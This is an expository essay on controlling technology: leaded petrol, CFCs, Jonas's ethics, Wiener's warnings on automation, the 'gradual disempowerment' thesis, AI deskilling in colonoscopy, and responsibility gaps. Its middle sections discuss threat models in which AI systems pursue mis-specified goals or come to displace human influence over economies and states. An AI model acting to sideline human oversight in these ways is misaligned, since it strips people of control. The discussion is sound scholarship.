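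In 1925, experts had good reason to suspect harm but could not prove it. Whether they knew enough to justify action depended on who had the burden of proof. Several doctors at the conference argued that the industry should show the fuel was safe before selling it. Under that rule, the evidence in 1925 would have justified keeping leaded petrol off the market. Officials instead waited for proof of harm and left the search for it to the companies with the most to lose, so much of the later ignorance was avoidable.

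An alternative to lead also existed. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting on petrol blended with 30 per cent alcohol, which he praised for preventing knock but thought expensive. Once General Motors had invested in lead, he and his superior denied that any alternative was available. Kovarik (1994), in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, argues that the industry chose lead over other viable options. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop describing leaded petrol as dangerous. By the 1960s histories of the oil industry no longer mentioned the alternatives.

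Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. For leaded petrol, the assumption about power is the most doubtful. The dilemma is framed as if a single controller were waiting for information, but in 1925 the people who wanted to act were mostly not the people who could.

Collingridge thought societies could cope with the dilemma. He advised them to choose technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply, and to keep several options open, even if one large system would cost less to run. A town with many small generators, for example, can replace a bad one more easily than it could replace a single huge power station. Leaded petrol does badly by these standards because its harm took decades to show and the lead remains in the soil after drivers have changed fuel.

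He also explained how forecasts can make a technology harder to change, through what he called the hedging circle. Suppose a power company expects demand to grow by 5 per cent but builds for 10, because a blackout would be worse than some spare capacity. It then sells the surplus cheaply, households buy electric heating, and demand grows by 9 per cent. The planners conclude that they were right to build extra and do the same the next year, so saving energy never looks like the safer investment, even though it might have been.

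Societies do sometimes regain control of an entrenched technology, as they did with leaded petrol. From the 1970s, American regulators required cleaner exhausts, and carmakers responded by fitting catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so new cars needed unleaded fuel. Children's blood lead levels fell quickly, and by 2012 nearly every country had phased out leaded petrol. The phase-out took about half a century to begin, so Collingridge was right that control would be slow.

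In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin described a bolder refusal. Japan had used firearms in large numbers in the wars of the sixteenth century, then largely stopped using them in battle for more than 200 years. Later historians have objected that Japanese villagers kept guns for hunting and for scaring animals off their crops, and that warriors needed few guns mainly because the country was at peace. Even so, the government restricted the making of guns and its restrictions held, which shows that a society doesn't have to adopt every effective weapon it knows about.

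The Japanese case also suggests that a country can keep refusing a technology while it has little to fear from rivals. The shogunate had defeated its rivals at home and faced little threat from abroad until American warships arrived in 1853. Collingridge thought that competition between firms or nations narrows their options, because they all race along the same path and none explores another. A country may have full control over a technology and still not dare to give it up while its neighbours keep theirs.

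Verbeek and his colleague Olya Kudina added a further difficulty in 2019. Even if people knew all of a technology's effects, the technology might change the standard they used to judge them. They studied online comments about Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera, and found people rethinking what privacy meant to them. A society that waits to see whether it objects to a new device may therefore lose its objections while it waits. That could be a sensible adjustment or a loss that nobody can see any longer, and people are more likely to recognize which it is if they have written down beforehand what they wanted to protect.

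### When power outruns foresight

Midgley later also invented chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Around 1930 they seemed clearly safer than the gases refrigerators had used until then, which could poison people or catch fire. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production.

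In this case the early ignorance was genuine. Nobody in 1930 knew enough about the upper atmosphere to give the kind of warning that Henderson gave about lead. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who had studied under Heidegger, thought that such cases called for a new kind of ethics. His argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) can be set out like this:

1. Older ethics dealt mostly with actions whose effects were close at hand, so ordinary foresight was enough to judge them.
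2. Modern technology lets people affect the whole planet and distant generations, sometimes irreversibly.
3. Their ability to predict these effects lags behind their ability to cause them.
4. Whoever has power over something vulnerable has a duty to look after it.
5. So people now have a duty to preserve the conditions for a genuinely human life in the future, and to find out what might endanger them.

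Jonas's argument depends most on the fourth premise. His model for it is a newborn child, to whom parents owe care even though the child has done nothing for them and can offer nothing in return. This helps him answer the objection that future people cannot have claims on anyone because they do not yet exist. Jonas grounds the duty in humanity's continued existence, so it doesn't depend on the rights of particular future individuals. But the comparison with parents is weaker here, because a baby is present and crying, and its parents know the duty is theirs.

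Jonas also proposed that when the stakes are this high and forecasts conflict, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. He argued that a person may gamble with her own possessions but has no right to gamble with the existence of humanity. Under this rule, governments would have had to act on CFCs in 1974, when manufacturers were objecting that Molina and Rowland had only a theory. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but CFCs break down so slowly that every further year of production added to the damage.

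His rule differs from ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. Suppose a project has a 99 per cent chance of a benefit *B* and a 1 per cent chance of a loss *L*. Someone who wants the best average result would go ahead whenever

0.99*B* > 0.01*L*

that is, whenever the loss is less than 99 times the benefit. If the loss were the end of humanity, Jonas would refuse however large *B* was. He would apparently also refuse if the chance were one in a billion, unless he could say how plausible a bad forecast has to be before it counts, and he gives no precise threshold.

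The rule can support adopting a new technology as well as rejecting it. In 1930 the frightening forecasts concerned the old refrigerants, which had already killed people in their homes, and anyone who gave the greatest weight to known dangers would have welcomed CFCs. Jonas could answer that a few household deaths do not threaten humanity, so his rule did not apply. But the rule then gave no guidance in 1930, when changing course would have been easiest. It helps only after somebody has forecast a threat to humanity, so his duty to look for threats matters more than his advice about weighing them.

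Jonas suspected that an autocratic government might be better than a democracy at imposing the necessary sacrifices, which alarmed critics. The history of leaded petrol suggests the opposite. For decades, a handful of experts with close ties to the industry dominated research on lead, a problem Collingridge named after the toxicologist Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading authority on lead. Independent scientists eventually corrected them. A government that can silence objectors would probably hear fewer of the warnings that Jonas wanted it to heed.

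### Machines faster than their operators

Jonas thought in generations, but foresight can also fail within seconds. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, addressed people who felt safe because a machine can only do what someone has put into it. His answer, which led to his warning about the purposes people give to machines, depends on speed:

1. A machine may act faster than people can understand what it is doing, even if they could understand it eventually.
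2. To prevent a bad result, people have to find out in time that they need to intervene.
3. A machine that learns may adopt strategies that its designers did not foresee.
4. So the ability to stop the machine is not enough, and people must make sure beforehand that it has the right purpose.

Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he can't sense his body's position. His main technical example was an IBM program that played draughts. It went over past games to adjust how much weight it gave to different features of the board, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training it could beat its programmer. That does no harm in a game, but Wiener expected that armies might train machines on war games in the same way, and a machine could then win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing the nation's survival.

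Arthur Samuel, who had programmed it, replied in the journal *Science* that September. In the extracts on Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer set.

Samuel was right that machines have no will, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on their having one. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If the factory made 10,000 unwanted bottles a day, he would have about 1.8 million after six months. Every bottle would follow from his own instructions, as Samuel said. The problem lies in the subsidiary intentions, because a person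 can set a rule without having time to work out everything that follows from it, as happened each time Samuel's own program beat him.

Samuel's reply is stronger as a claim about responsibility. If a machine's aims all derive from people, nobody can excuse a disaster by saying that the machine wanted it. Samuel (1981) still held this view two decades later. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, he called Wiener's later fears "almost paranoid" and largely unjustified, and complained that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings. Wiener could have accepted the last point, since the owner of the bottle factory failed by giving a fast machine a careless goal. They disagreed about whether such failings were likely to be serious.

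Readers concerned with AI have since taken Wiener's side. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, notes a strong overlap between his paper and later discussions of AI risk. In one passage, Wiener compares the owner of an intelligent machine to a Roman slaveholder with a clever Greek philosopher as his slave. The owner wants both intelligence and obedience, but Wiener thought nobody could have both completely. In a later book, quoted in The Marginalian (2019), he warned readers not to expect "a comfortable hammock" with robots to wait on them.

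Wiener also saw that a process can be too slow for the people in it to see where it leads. He wrote that science develops so slowly that 50 years of it are like a day in a person's life, and a scientist can survey only a small part of what her work will lead to. Midgley, who helped develop CFCs, died in 1944, thirty years before Molina and Rowland published their warning about them.

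## How people could lose influence without any machine taking over

Ellul and Winner worried about technical systems that change what people want, but those systems still needed people to work in them and buy from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that if that need disappeared, institutions would have less and less reason to serve people. People could then lose their influence over economies, cultures and governments even if no AI system ever sought power.

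### Why institutions serve people

Most large institutions do roughly what people want much of the time, partly because people control them deliberately, by voting, striking or taking their business elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions can't run without people, which is harder to notice because it has always been true. In the United States, payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. (The first figure is a share of income and the second a share of spending, so they can add up to more than 100.) A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can afford it because somebody wants her work too.

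Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence helped make states more responsive. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police, and those people may refuse an order.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs spread from person to person, and those that ruin a community tend to disappear along with it. A sect that forbids its members to have children, for instance, survives only while it finds converts. This protection exists because ideas have always needed living people to carry them. It is weak, since many harmful ideas have lasted for centuries. But if AI systems produced most culture and passed it to each other, an idea could spread however much it harmed people.

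Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sums to do. An AI system that could both choose the tasks and do them might leave people with nothing to contribute. Firms that kept people in charge would then lose business to rivals whose software decided faster and incurred no payroll taxes. The change could start before the technology was ready. If students and employers expect AI to take over a profession, they have less reason to pay for years of training in it. Fewer people can then do the work, which strengthens the case for automating it.

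Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people have less and less say in what happens, though they may be richer than today, living on dividends or state payments. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

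Political scientists call a government a "rentier state" if it is funded largely by income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect revenue from AI to weaken the tie between governments and citizens in the same way. The figures below are invented, in billions a year, and ignore indirect effects.

| | Before AI replaces most workers | After |
|---|---|---|
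| Taxes on wages and household spending | 80 | 15 |
| Taxes on companies | 20 | 105 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 120 |
| Loss if a tenth of taxpayers stop paying | 8 | 1.5 |
| Loss if companies paying a fifth of company tax leave | 4 | 21 |

The government is richer, and nobody has rigged an election. But the finance minister now has much more to fear from companies leaving than from angry taxpayers, who used to be the greater threat. When the largest AI firm asks her to drop a rule requiring a person to approve every dismissal, she is inclined to agree. More jobs disappear, and revenue from taxes on wages falls further.

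A government could pay displaced workers a monthly income. They would then depend on the state just as it came to depend less on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it solves an economic problem by relying on a government whose reasons to serve people are weakening. Universities would also become harder to defend in the budget, since graduates would no longer bring in much tax. And AI firms could spend some of their profits persuading voters that all this was progress, much as tobacco companies used their money to influence legislators and public attitudes.

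Oil states are imperfect evidence for this account. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which shows that good institutions can survive a windfall if they are there first. But Norwegians also kept working and paying taxes, so their example doesn't show what a democracy would do if it hardly needed its citizens.

### Losing the skill to take the work back

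People could reverse such a change only if they were able to do the work again. Some of the best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, which they then used on some days and not on others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that the same doctors did without AI in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

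The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, but the drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Something else could still have changed between the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and other trends over time. Choosing the AI days at random doesn't rule out such changes, because the study compares an earlier period with a later one. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so they may mostly have missed the less dangerous ones, although advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to settle this.

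The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill. A larger Norwegian trial has since produced evidence against such a loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across.

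| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's polyp detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That is consistent with a modest loss of skill, but hardly with one as large as in Poland, where the adjusted figure was 0.69. The result for the less experienced group is less certain, because three of its seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

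Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have come to rely on the AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps.

AI might also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who trained with AI did better in their later independent work than those who trained conventionally, though the study covered only six people.

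Such studies can show whether a particular person does worse without a tool she is used to, and how quickly she recovers. A hospital could use them to decide whether its doctors need regular days without AI. But no number of them can show whether a civilisation is losing control of itself, because skill and influence can change independently. Most people today are worse at mental arithmetic than a Victorian clerk, but they have more political power than he had. An endoscopist could also keep all her skill and still lose her bargaining power if the hospital no longer needed her. It would be more relevant to know whether hospitals keep training new endoscopists once AI can do the job.

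### Why people might keep their influence anyway

People might always be able to find work, but at wages too low to cover the cost of their food. Machines have been replacing workers for two centuries, and people have found other work. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, accepted in an interview with 80,000 Hours that there is always more useful work to do. Economists add that people can gain from trading with a more productive partner, as long as each side does what it is relatively best at, but this doesn't guarantee them a living wage. Duvenaud also pointed out that employers don't hire 12-year-olds, even for a dollar an hour, because supervising them is too much trouble. Once machines are more reliable than adults, hiring an adult for important work might seem as irresponsible as hiring a child does now.

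People who can't earn wages could still get income from what they own. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, they will have little to save, because copying them is so cheap that competition may push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on. Governments could tax the rest. People would still have most of the money, so companies would still have to make what people wanted. Davidson expects wealth to become far more concentrated, but he sees no reason to think *everyone* would lose power.

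Kulveit answered in the comments that property and taxes depend on a state that enforces them. People who live on dividends and state payments have more to lose if the state stops protecting them. Another commenter said that a worker who loses her savings can still earn money, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Kulveit also doubted that formal power guarantees real power, since British officials still collect customs duties in the King's name, but he has very little say in what happens to the money.

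Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, both after confronting Parliament. The objection is a good one, because the thesis is supposed to describe people losing power without anyone seizing it. A better comparison is the English landowners Kulveit and colleagues mention in the paper, who began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's 2025 forum post about the paper, draws a more cheerful lesson from the aristocracy's decline, which most people don't regret, but in that case the power went to other humans.

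Davidson's hardest question is why the few dozen people he expects to control the leading states and AI companies would let their power slip away. He argues that they would have every reason to keep it, that honest AI systems would warn them before they lost it, and that so few people should be able to agree to hold back. Kulveit replied that this misunderstands large organisations, in which the person nominally in charge is often closer to a servant than a master. One of the co-authors added that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power followed by handing everything to their AI. Duvenaud gave the example of the First World War, which many people could see coming but nobody managed to prevent.

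These answers show that leaders could fail to coordinate, but not that they probably would. Davidson tried to make the best case for the thesis and found it more convincing than he had expected. He still guessed that if developers learned to make AI do what people intend, the disempowerment of all humans would be about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

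In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. A lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against her, but societies rarely unite like that. Cowen sees no reason to expect AI systems to do so either, and thinks lasting checks and balances are far more likely. His argument works better against scenarios in which AI systems conspire than against the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, which requires only that many firms and governments each find it cheaper to do without people. Duvenaud agrees that ordinary people have never had much control over governments, but he thinks being needed protected them: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

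Pensioners are a difficult case for that view. Most no longer work and few could fight, but democracies spend large sums on them. Voting seems to protect them even though the economy could manage without their labour. Duvenaud could reply that today's workers support pensions because they expect to need them, and that a society without workers would lack this motive. Still, the case suggests that laws and habits can keep protecting people long after employers have stopped needing them.

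People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Real societies contain movements, parties and conflicts, and people act on what they expect a technology to do as well as on what it has done. A false rumour can start a run that ruins a bank. Similarly, fear of losing influence could set off strikes or new laws long before AI had replaced most workers. This kind of opposition stopped the supersonic airliner in Winner's example, although powerful firms depended on it.

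Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect it to weaken. A strike has little force if the employer doesn't need the strikers, and a government with automated police doesn't have to worry that officers will side with the crowd. Jedlička's criticism is therefore strongest for the early stages, when workers can still stop production and soldiers can still disobey. Successful resistance would probably have to happen during those stages.

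AI could make resistance easier. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests, and Kulveit and colleagues list a similar remedy. Someone who could never afford a lawyer or read a 900-page bill might learn overnight which clause would take away her home. Duvenaud calls such advisers the biggest reason for hope, but doubts that governments would allow fully loyal ones. A nervous government might start by restricting AIs that would help their owners organise effective protests.

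### What would count for or against the thesis

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much of popular culture humans make, and how well voting still changes policy. A falling labour share would not by itself distinguish their prediction from Davidson's, because it fits both. Rising wages would not refute their prediction either, because in a simple model they present, wages first grow and then collapse before automation is complete.

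The thesis could fit any outcome, since people could lose relative power during what looks like prosperity. Comparing countries would test it better, because some will replace workers sooner than others. Evidence would favour the thesis if governments that came to depend on AI revenue began to ignore public opinion more than similar governments that still taxed wages. Evidence would also favour it if countries passed popular laws to keep people in important jobs, then abandoned those laws as less scrupulous rivals pulled ahead.

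The thesis would look much weaker if governments kept obeying election results after they stopped needing their citizens' taxes, or if costly limits on AI survived for decades despite foreign competition. Evidence that people with AI advisers had started winning more of their disputes with officials and large companies would also count against it. Nobody can observe any of this yet on the scale that matters, because no country has replaced most of its workers with AI.

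Davidson would therefore leave most of the work until later, because a gradual process gives people time to study it and they will have better AI to help them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that by then people will have lost the means of correcting it. The history of leaded petrol offers some support to each side. The delay did great harm, but the public could still force a change half a century later because people could vote and regulators answered to voters. Governments can reduce the risk of waiting by measuring now how responsive they are to voters, and by deciding in advance how large a fall would oblige them to act.

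## Whether AI leaves harms that no one is responsible for

As institutions hand more of their work to machines, they will also do more of their harm through them, and the people involved may be able to say truthfully that it was not their fault. If all of them are right, nobody is responsible for the harm. Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), where his examples include lifts and robot pets.

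### The argument from lost control

People normally share out responsibility for a machine in a simple way. The manufacturer states what the machine will do, and anyone who uses it as instructed accepts responsibility for the results. If a man burns down his house with a candle, it is his fault, but if the candle explodes, it is the maker's. Matthias thinks this is fair because responsibility goes to whoever had control. He argues that learning machines upset the arrangement:

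1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which requires her to be able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that keeps learning while in use acts on rules that its makers did not write and its operators cannot predict.
3. So neither the makers nor the operators are responsible for some of the things it does.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
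5. So for some harms, no one is responsible.

Matthias says little about the fourth step, but most readers have granted it, since a lift doesn't understand moral reasons. He is mainly concerned with the second. He imagines a robot pet that learns to save its battery by galloping and then knocks over a child. He also describes a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that she misses a meeting and her company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually become as short as possible, but it can't use that proof to predict what the lifts will do on a particular morning. It also can't remove such mistakes as it would remove a defect, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

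Having an expert check every decision would restore control, but it would often remove the reason for using the machine. One of Matthias's examples is software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, meant for rural areas with no senior pathologist. If a pathologist were available to check each diagnosis, the clinic would not need the software. Matthias also thinks that society will not give up such machines, because fixed rules cannot handle tasks like traffic control and medical diagnosis. He concludes that law and morality will have to change.

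The argument moves too quickly from the second step to the third. The lift manufacturer could not foresee that this executive would miss this meeting, but it sold its lifts knowing that they would sometimes strand people. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if it failed to advertise the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it has become his critics' main point.

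### Weapons and the wish to punish

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, he thinks such a weapon could be autonomous enough to excuse its developers and commanders, but not enough to be responsible itself. Suppose it bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers did not tell it to, the commander could not have predicted it, and punishing a machine that cannot suffer would be pointless. Sparrow holds that armies may wage war only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. He therefore concluded that armies should not use these weapons, whereas Matthias wanted to adapt morality to the machines.

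A commander who sends out a weapon knowing that nobody can predict what it will attack is risking other people's lives, and she might be responsible for taking that risk even if she could not have known the outcome. A gap in responsibility would remain only if the risk had been reasonable.

In 2016 John Danaher described a "retribution gap". When someone suffers a serious harm, people want to see the culprit punished. If a robot caused the harm, they will look for a culprit among its makers and users, who may have done nothing bad enough to deserve punishment. Danaher's point is partly psychological, so it could be true even if no one deserved blame. He worried that people would then look for a scapegoat, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). For example, after a self-driving bus killed a child, a prosecutor under public pressure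 might charge the attendant on board, who had two seconds to react. In a later paper Danaher argued that some gaps may be welcome, because handing tragic choices to machines can spare people the burden of making them.

### Four things that can be missing

"Responsibility" has several meanings, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI can leave a gap in at least four of them.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
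|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | A self-driving car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain her own reasons to others | A doctor cannot tell her patient why she reached a diagnosis, because it came from an AI system |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | A government agency relies on a private company's AI, which the public cannot easily examine |
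| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to fulfil it | Engineers and managers think only about the technical benefits of a system |

Matthias wrote mainly about culpability. The other three gaps can exist even if nothing goes wrong. For instance, the doctor may be unable to explain her diagnosis even if it is correct.

Culpability gaps are also older than AI. In a large bureaucracy or company, many people may each contribute a little to a disaster without any of them doing anything seriously wrong. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. AI adds more contributors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list those that might be involved in one automated car: its driver, the manufacturer, two software suppliers, all the other drivers whose data the car has learned from, and three public agencies that set standards, manage traffic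 and license drivers.

If the people in such a network can regularly avoid blame, they have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that a technical or legal fix alone would be enough. Software that explains its diagnoses will not help a patient much if the hospital gives the doctor no time to talk to her. They favour designing the whole system, including its people and institutions, for meaningful human control. Their list also suggests that a failure in one kind of responsibility can make someone responsible in another sense. If engineers should have considered the risk to pedestrians and never did, they lacked active responsibility, and they are to blame for the crash for that reason.

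### The case against gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that culpability gaps exist at all. The fuller version of their argument, by Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, defines a responsibility gap as a case that meets two conditions:

- An artificial agent did something "for which blame is fitting".
- Nobody can properly blame any human being for it.

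They argue that every supposed example fails one condition or the other. Some harms are simply accidents. People tend to assume that a terrible outcome must be somebody's fault, but blame is not fitting when a person had a good justification or excuse.

In other cases, the blame belongs to people who could have acted earlier, as when a drunk driver is blamed for setting off at all. People can also be to blame for damage they didn't do themselves. Someone who sabotages another person's car, for example, is responsible for the crash that follows. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use the term "enablers" for those who make it possible for an artificial agent to act, such as its designers, manufacturers and regulators. A self-driving car has no driver to blame, but its engineers may have been negligent years before the crash. Similarly, a company that uses a machine in order to escape blame is blameworthy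 for setting up the scheme.

Sparrow supported his case by observing that if a human had done what the weapon did, "they would immediately be charged with a war crime". Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine that cannot grasp moral reasons is more like a small child than a soldier. When a toddler starts a fire, nobody thinks that someone must be to blame, though people do ask whether an adult left the matches out.

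Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap, where blame is fitting but it is impossible to blame anyone, is incoherent. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So whenever blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.

This shows that someone must be a suitable target, but not that the target must be human, so it shows less than they claim. Many philosophers think companies can deserve blame, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks adopt that view as a working assumption. If a company deserved blame and none of its staff did, both conditions would hold without contradiction.

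A defender of gaps could also define them differently. *Responsibility gaps* (Da Silva 2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under the leading theories and how much we firmly intuit that we should assign. Such a mismatch is possible because we can have intuitions that no theory can justify. The dispute is then about whether to trust those intuitions, and the toddler case is a good reason not to trust them very far.

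Oimann and Tollon trace the disagreement to an older one. Some philosophers hold that facts about a person's control and knowledge settle whether she is responsible, and that others should blame her only if she is. Others follow Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that practices such as resentment and forgiveness are more basic, and that to be responsible is to be a proper target of them. In the literature Oimann and Tollon examined, everyone who believed in responsibility gaps belonged to the first camp. This makes sense, because if responsibility depends on our practices, we can adapt those practices to new machines. But a practice can be bad. Toddlers would not become blameworthy if most people began to blame them, and a new custom of blaming the owners of self-driving cars would likewise need some justification beyond being widespread.

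### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is that some machines are too dangerous. They say an agent has a *control gap* when its causal control falls short of the moral control it ought to have, or at least imitate. Moral control is the ability that makes someone a moral agent. A self-driving car doesn't have this ability, but its makers can build the car to behave as if it did, for example by slowing down near a school.

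They decide how much control is enough by looking at risk. A drunk driver and a sober driver with the sun in her eyes may cause the same harm, but only the drunk driver has exposed other people to an unacceptable risk. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people, so a self-driving car that is slightly safer than the average driver might still have a control gap.

A control gap can exist for years before it causes an accident, so engineers can look for it in advance. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that enablers have a duty to close it and describe four ways to do so. Enablers could turn the artificial agent into a moral agent, which is more realistic for organisations than for machines. They could give its operators meaningful human control. They could add safety barriers, such as a backup power supply or a hard limit on how much a trader can risk. Or they could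 restrict where the agent operates, for instance by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

However, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also write that if an artificial agent has a control gap, its enablers "must have failed to fulfill their duty". The history of CFCs suggests otherwise, since the people who introduced them created an enormous risk that nobody could have foreseen then. An AI system could be dangerous in a similar way. If "unacceptable risk" means a risk that people could have known about, such a system has no control gap, however much damage it does. If it means the actual risk, the system has a control gap that is nobody's fault. The second reading is more useful to engineers, who want to find hidden dangers, but under that reading a control gap doesn't guarantee that someone is to blame.

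*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) concludes that the existing concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes replacing it with two others. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. After a crash, for example, the records may not show whether the sensors or the braking software failed. The makers of one of them may well be to blame, and better records would show which. A *control misalignment* is a fault in how control is distributed. If a nurse has to supervise an automatic drug pump but has no authority to stop it, better records won't help, and the hospital needs to give her that authority.

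### Too many responsible people

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, takes the opposite view from Matthias and argues that AI makes too many people responsible. Responsibility here means having to answer to those who were harmed. Kiener holds that people must do this whenever they helped cause a harm they had a duty to guard against, even if they were not at fault. Engineers, testers, regulators and users all have such duties, so many people may have to answer for an accident with a self-driving car.

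In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has bought fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up and skids. The crash would not have happened without both the software and the tyres, but Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole of it. He borrows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's phrase that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If an inspector had also contributed, Carol would not owe the victims any less. The size of her contribution might affect how strong her duty is, or whom the victims should approach first. But if her software had been a faulty backup that never ran, she would not have to answer for the crash, because she would not have helped to cause it.

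So much responsibility creates a dilemma. Kiener thinks making everyone answer would be impractical, and picking out a few people arbitrarily would be unjust. The worry about impracticality seems exaggerated for large accidents, since public inquiries often hear dozens of witnesses. It is more convincing for small and frequent harms, such as thousands of unfair rejections by a hiring system. To avoid the injustice, Kiener suggests that somebody could volunteer to take responsibility, and holding her to it would then not wrong her. Another option would be to adapt the rule in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, which assigns responsibility according to how much prior control people had and how much they expected to benefit personally. A car company's directors would then be held responsible before a tester on a fixed wage.

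Kiener's claim about explanation bears on Matthias's argument even though it is not about blame. Matthias began by saying that to call someone responsible can mean either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or that she is a proper target of attitudes such as resentment. He thought both required control. Kiener disagrees with him about the first, though they could still agree about the second.

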